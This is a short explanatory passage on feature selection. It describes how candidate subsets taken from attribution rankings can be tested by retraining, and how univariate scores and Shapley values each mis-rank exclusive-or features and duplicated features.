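An experimenter can take candidate subsets from several attribution rankings and retrain the model on each. With 20 features, five rankings and every possible cut-off, this requires at most 100 trainings, whereas testing every subset would require more than a million. Errors in the attribution scores can still exclude a good subset from the candidates, but they don't affect the measured accuracy of the subsets that are tested.

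The choice of scores determines which mistakes retraining can correct. Univariate scores rank both features of the exclusive-or near the bottom, so a short list may never include the pair. Shapley values rank these features higher, but they also rank both copies of a duplicated feature highly. That mistake is easier to fix, because retraining without one copy shows that it is redundant.
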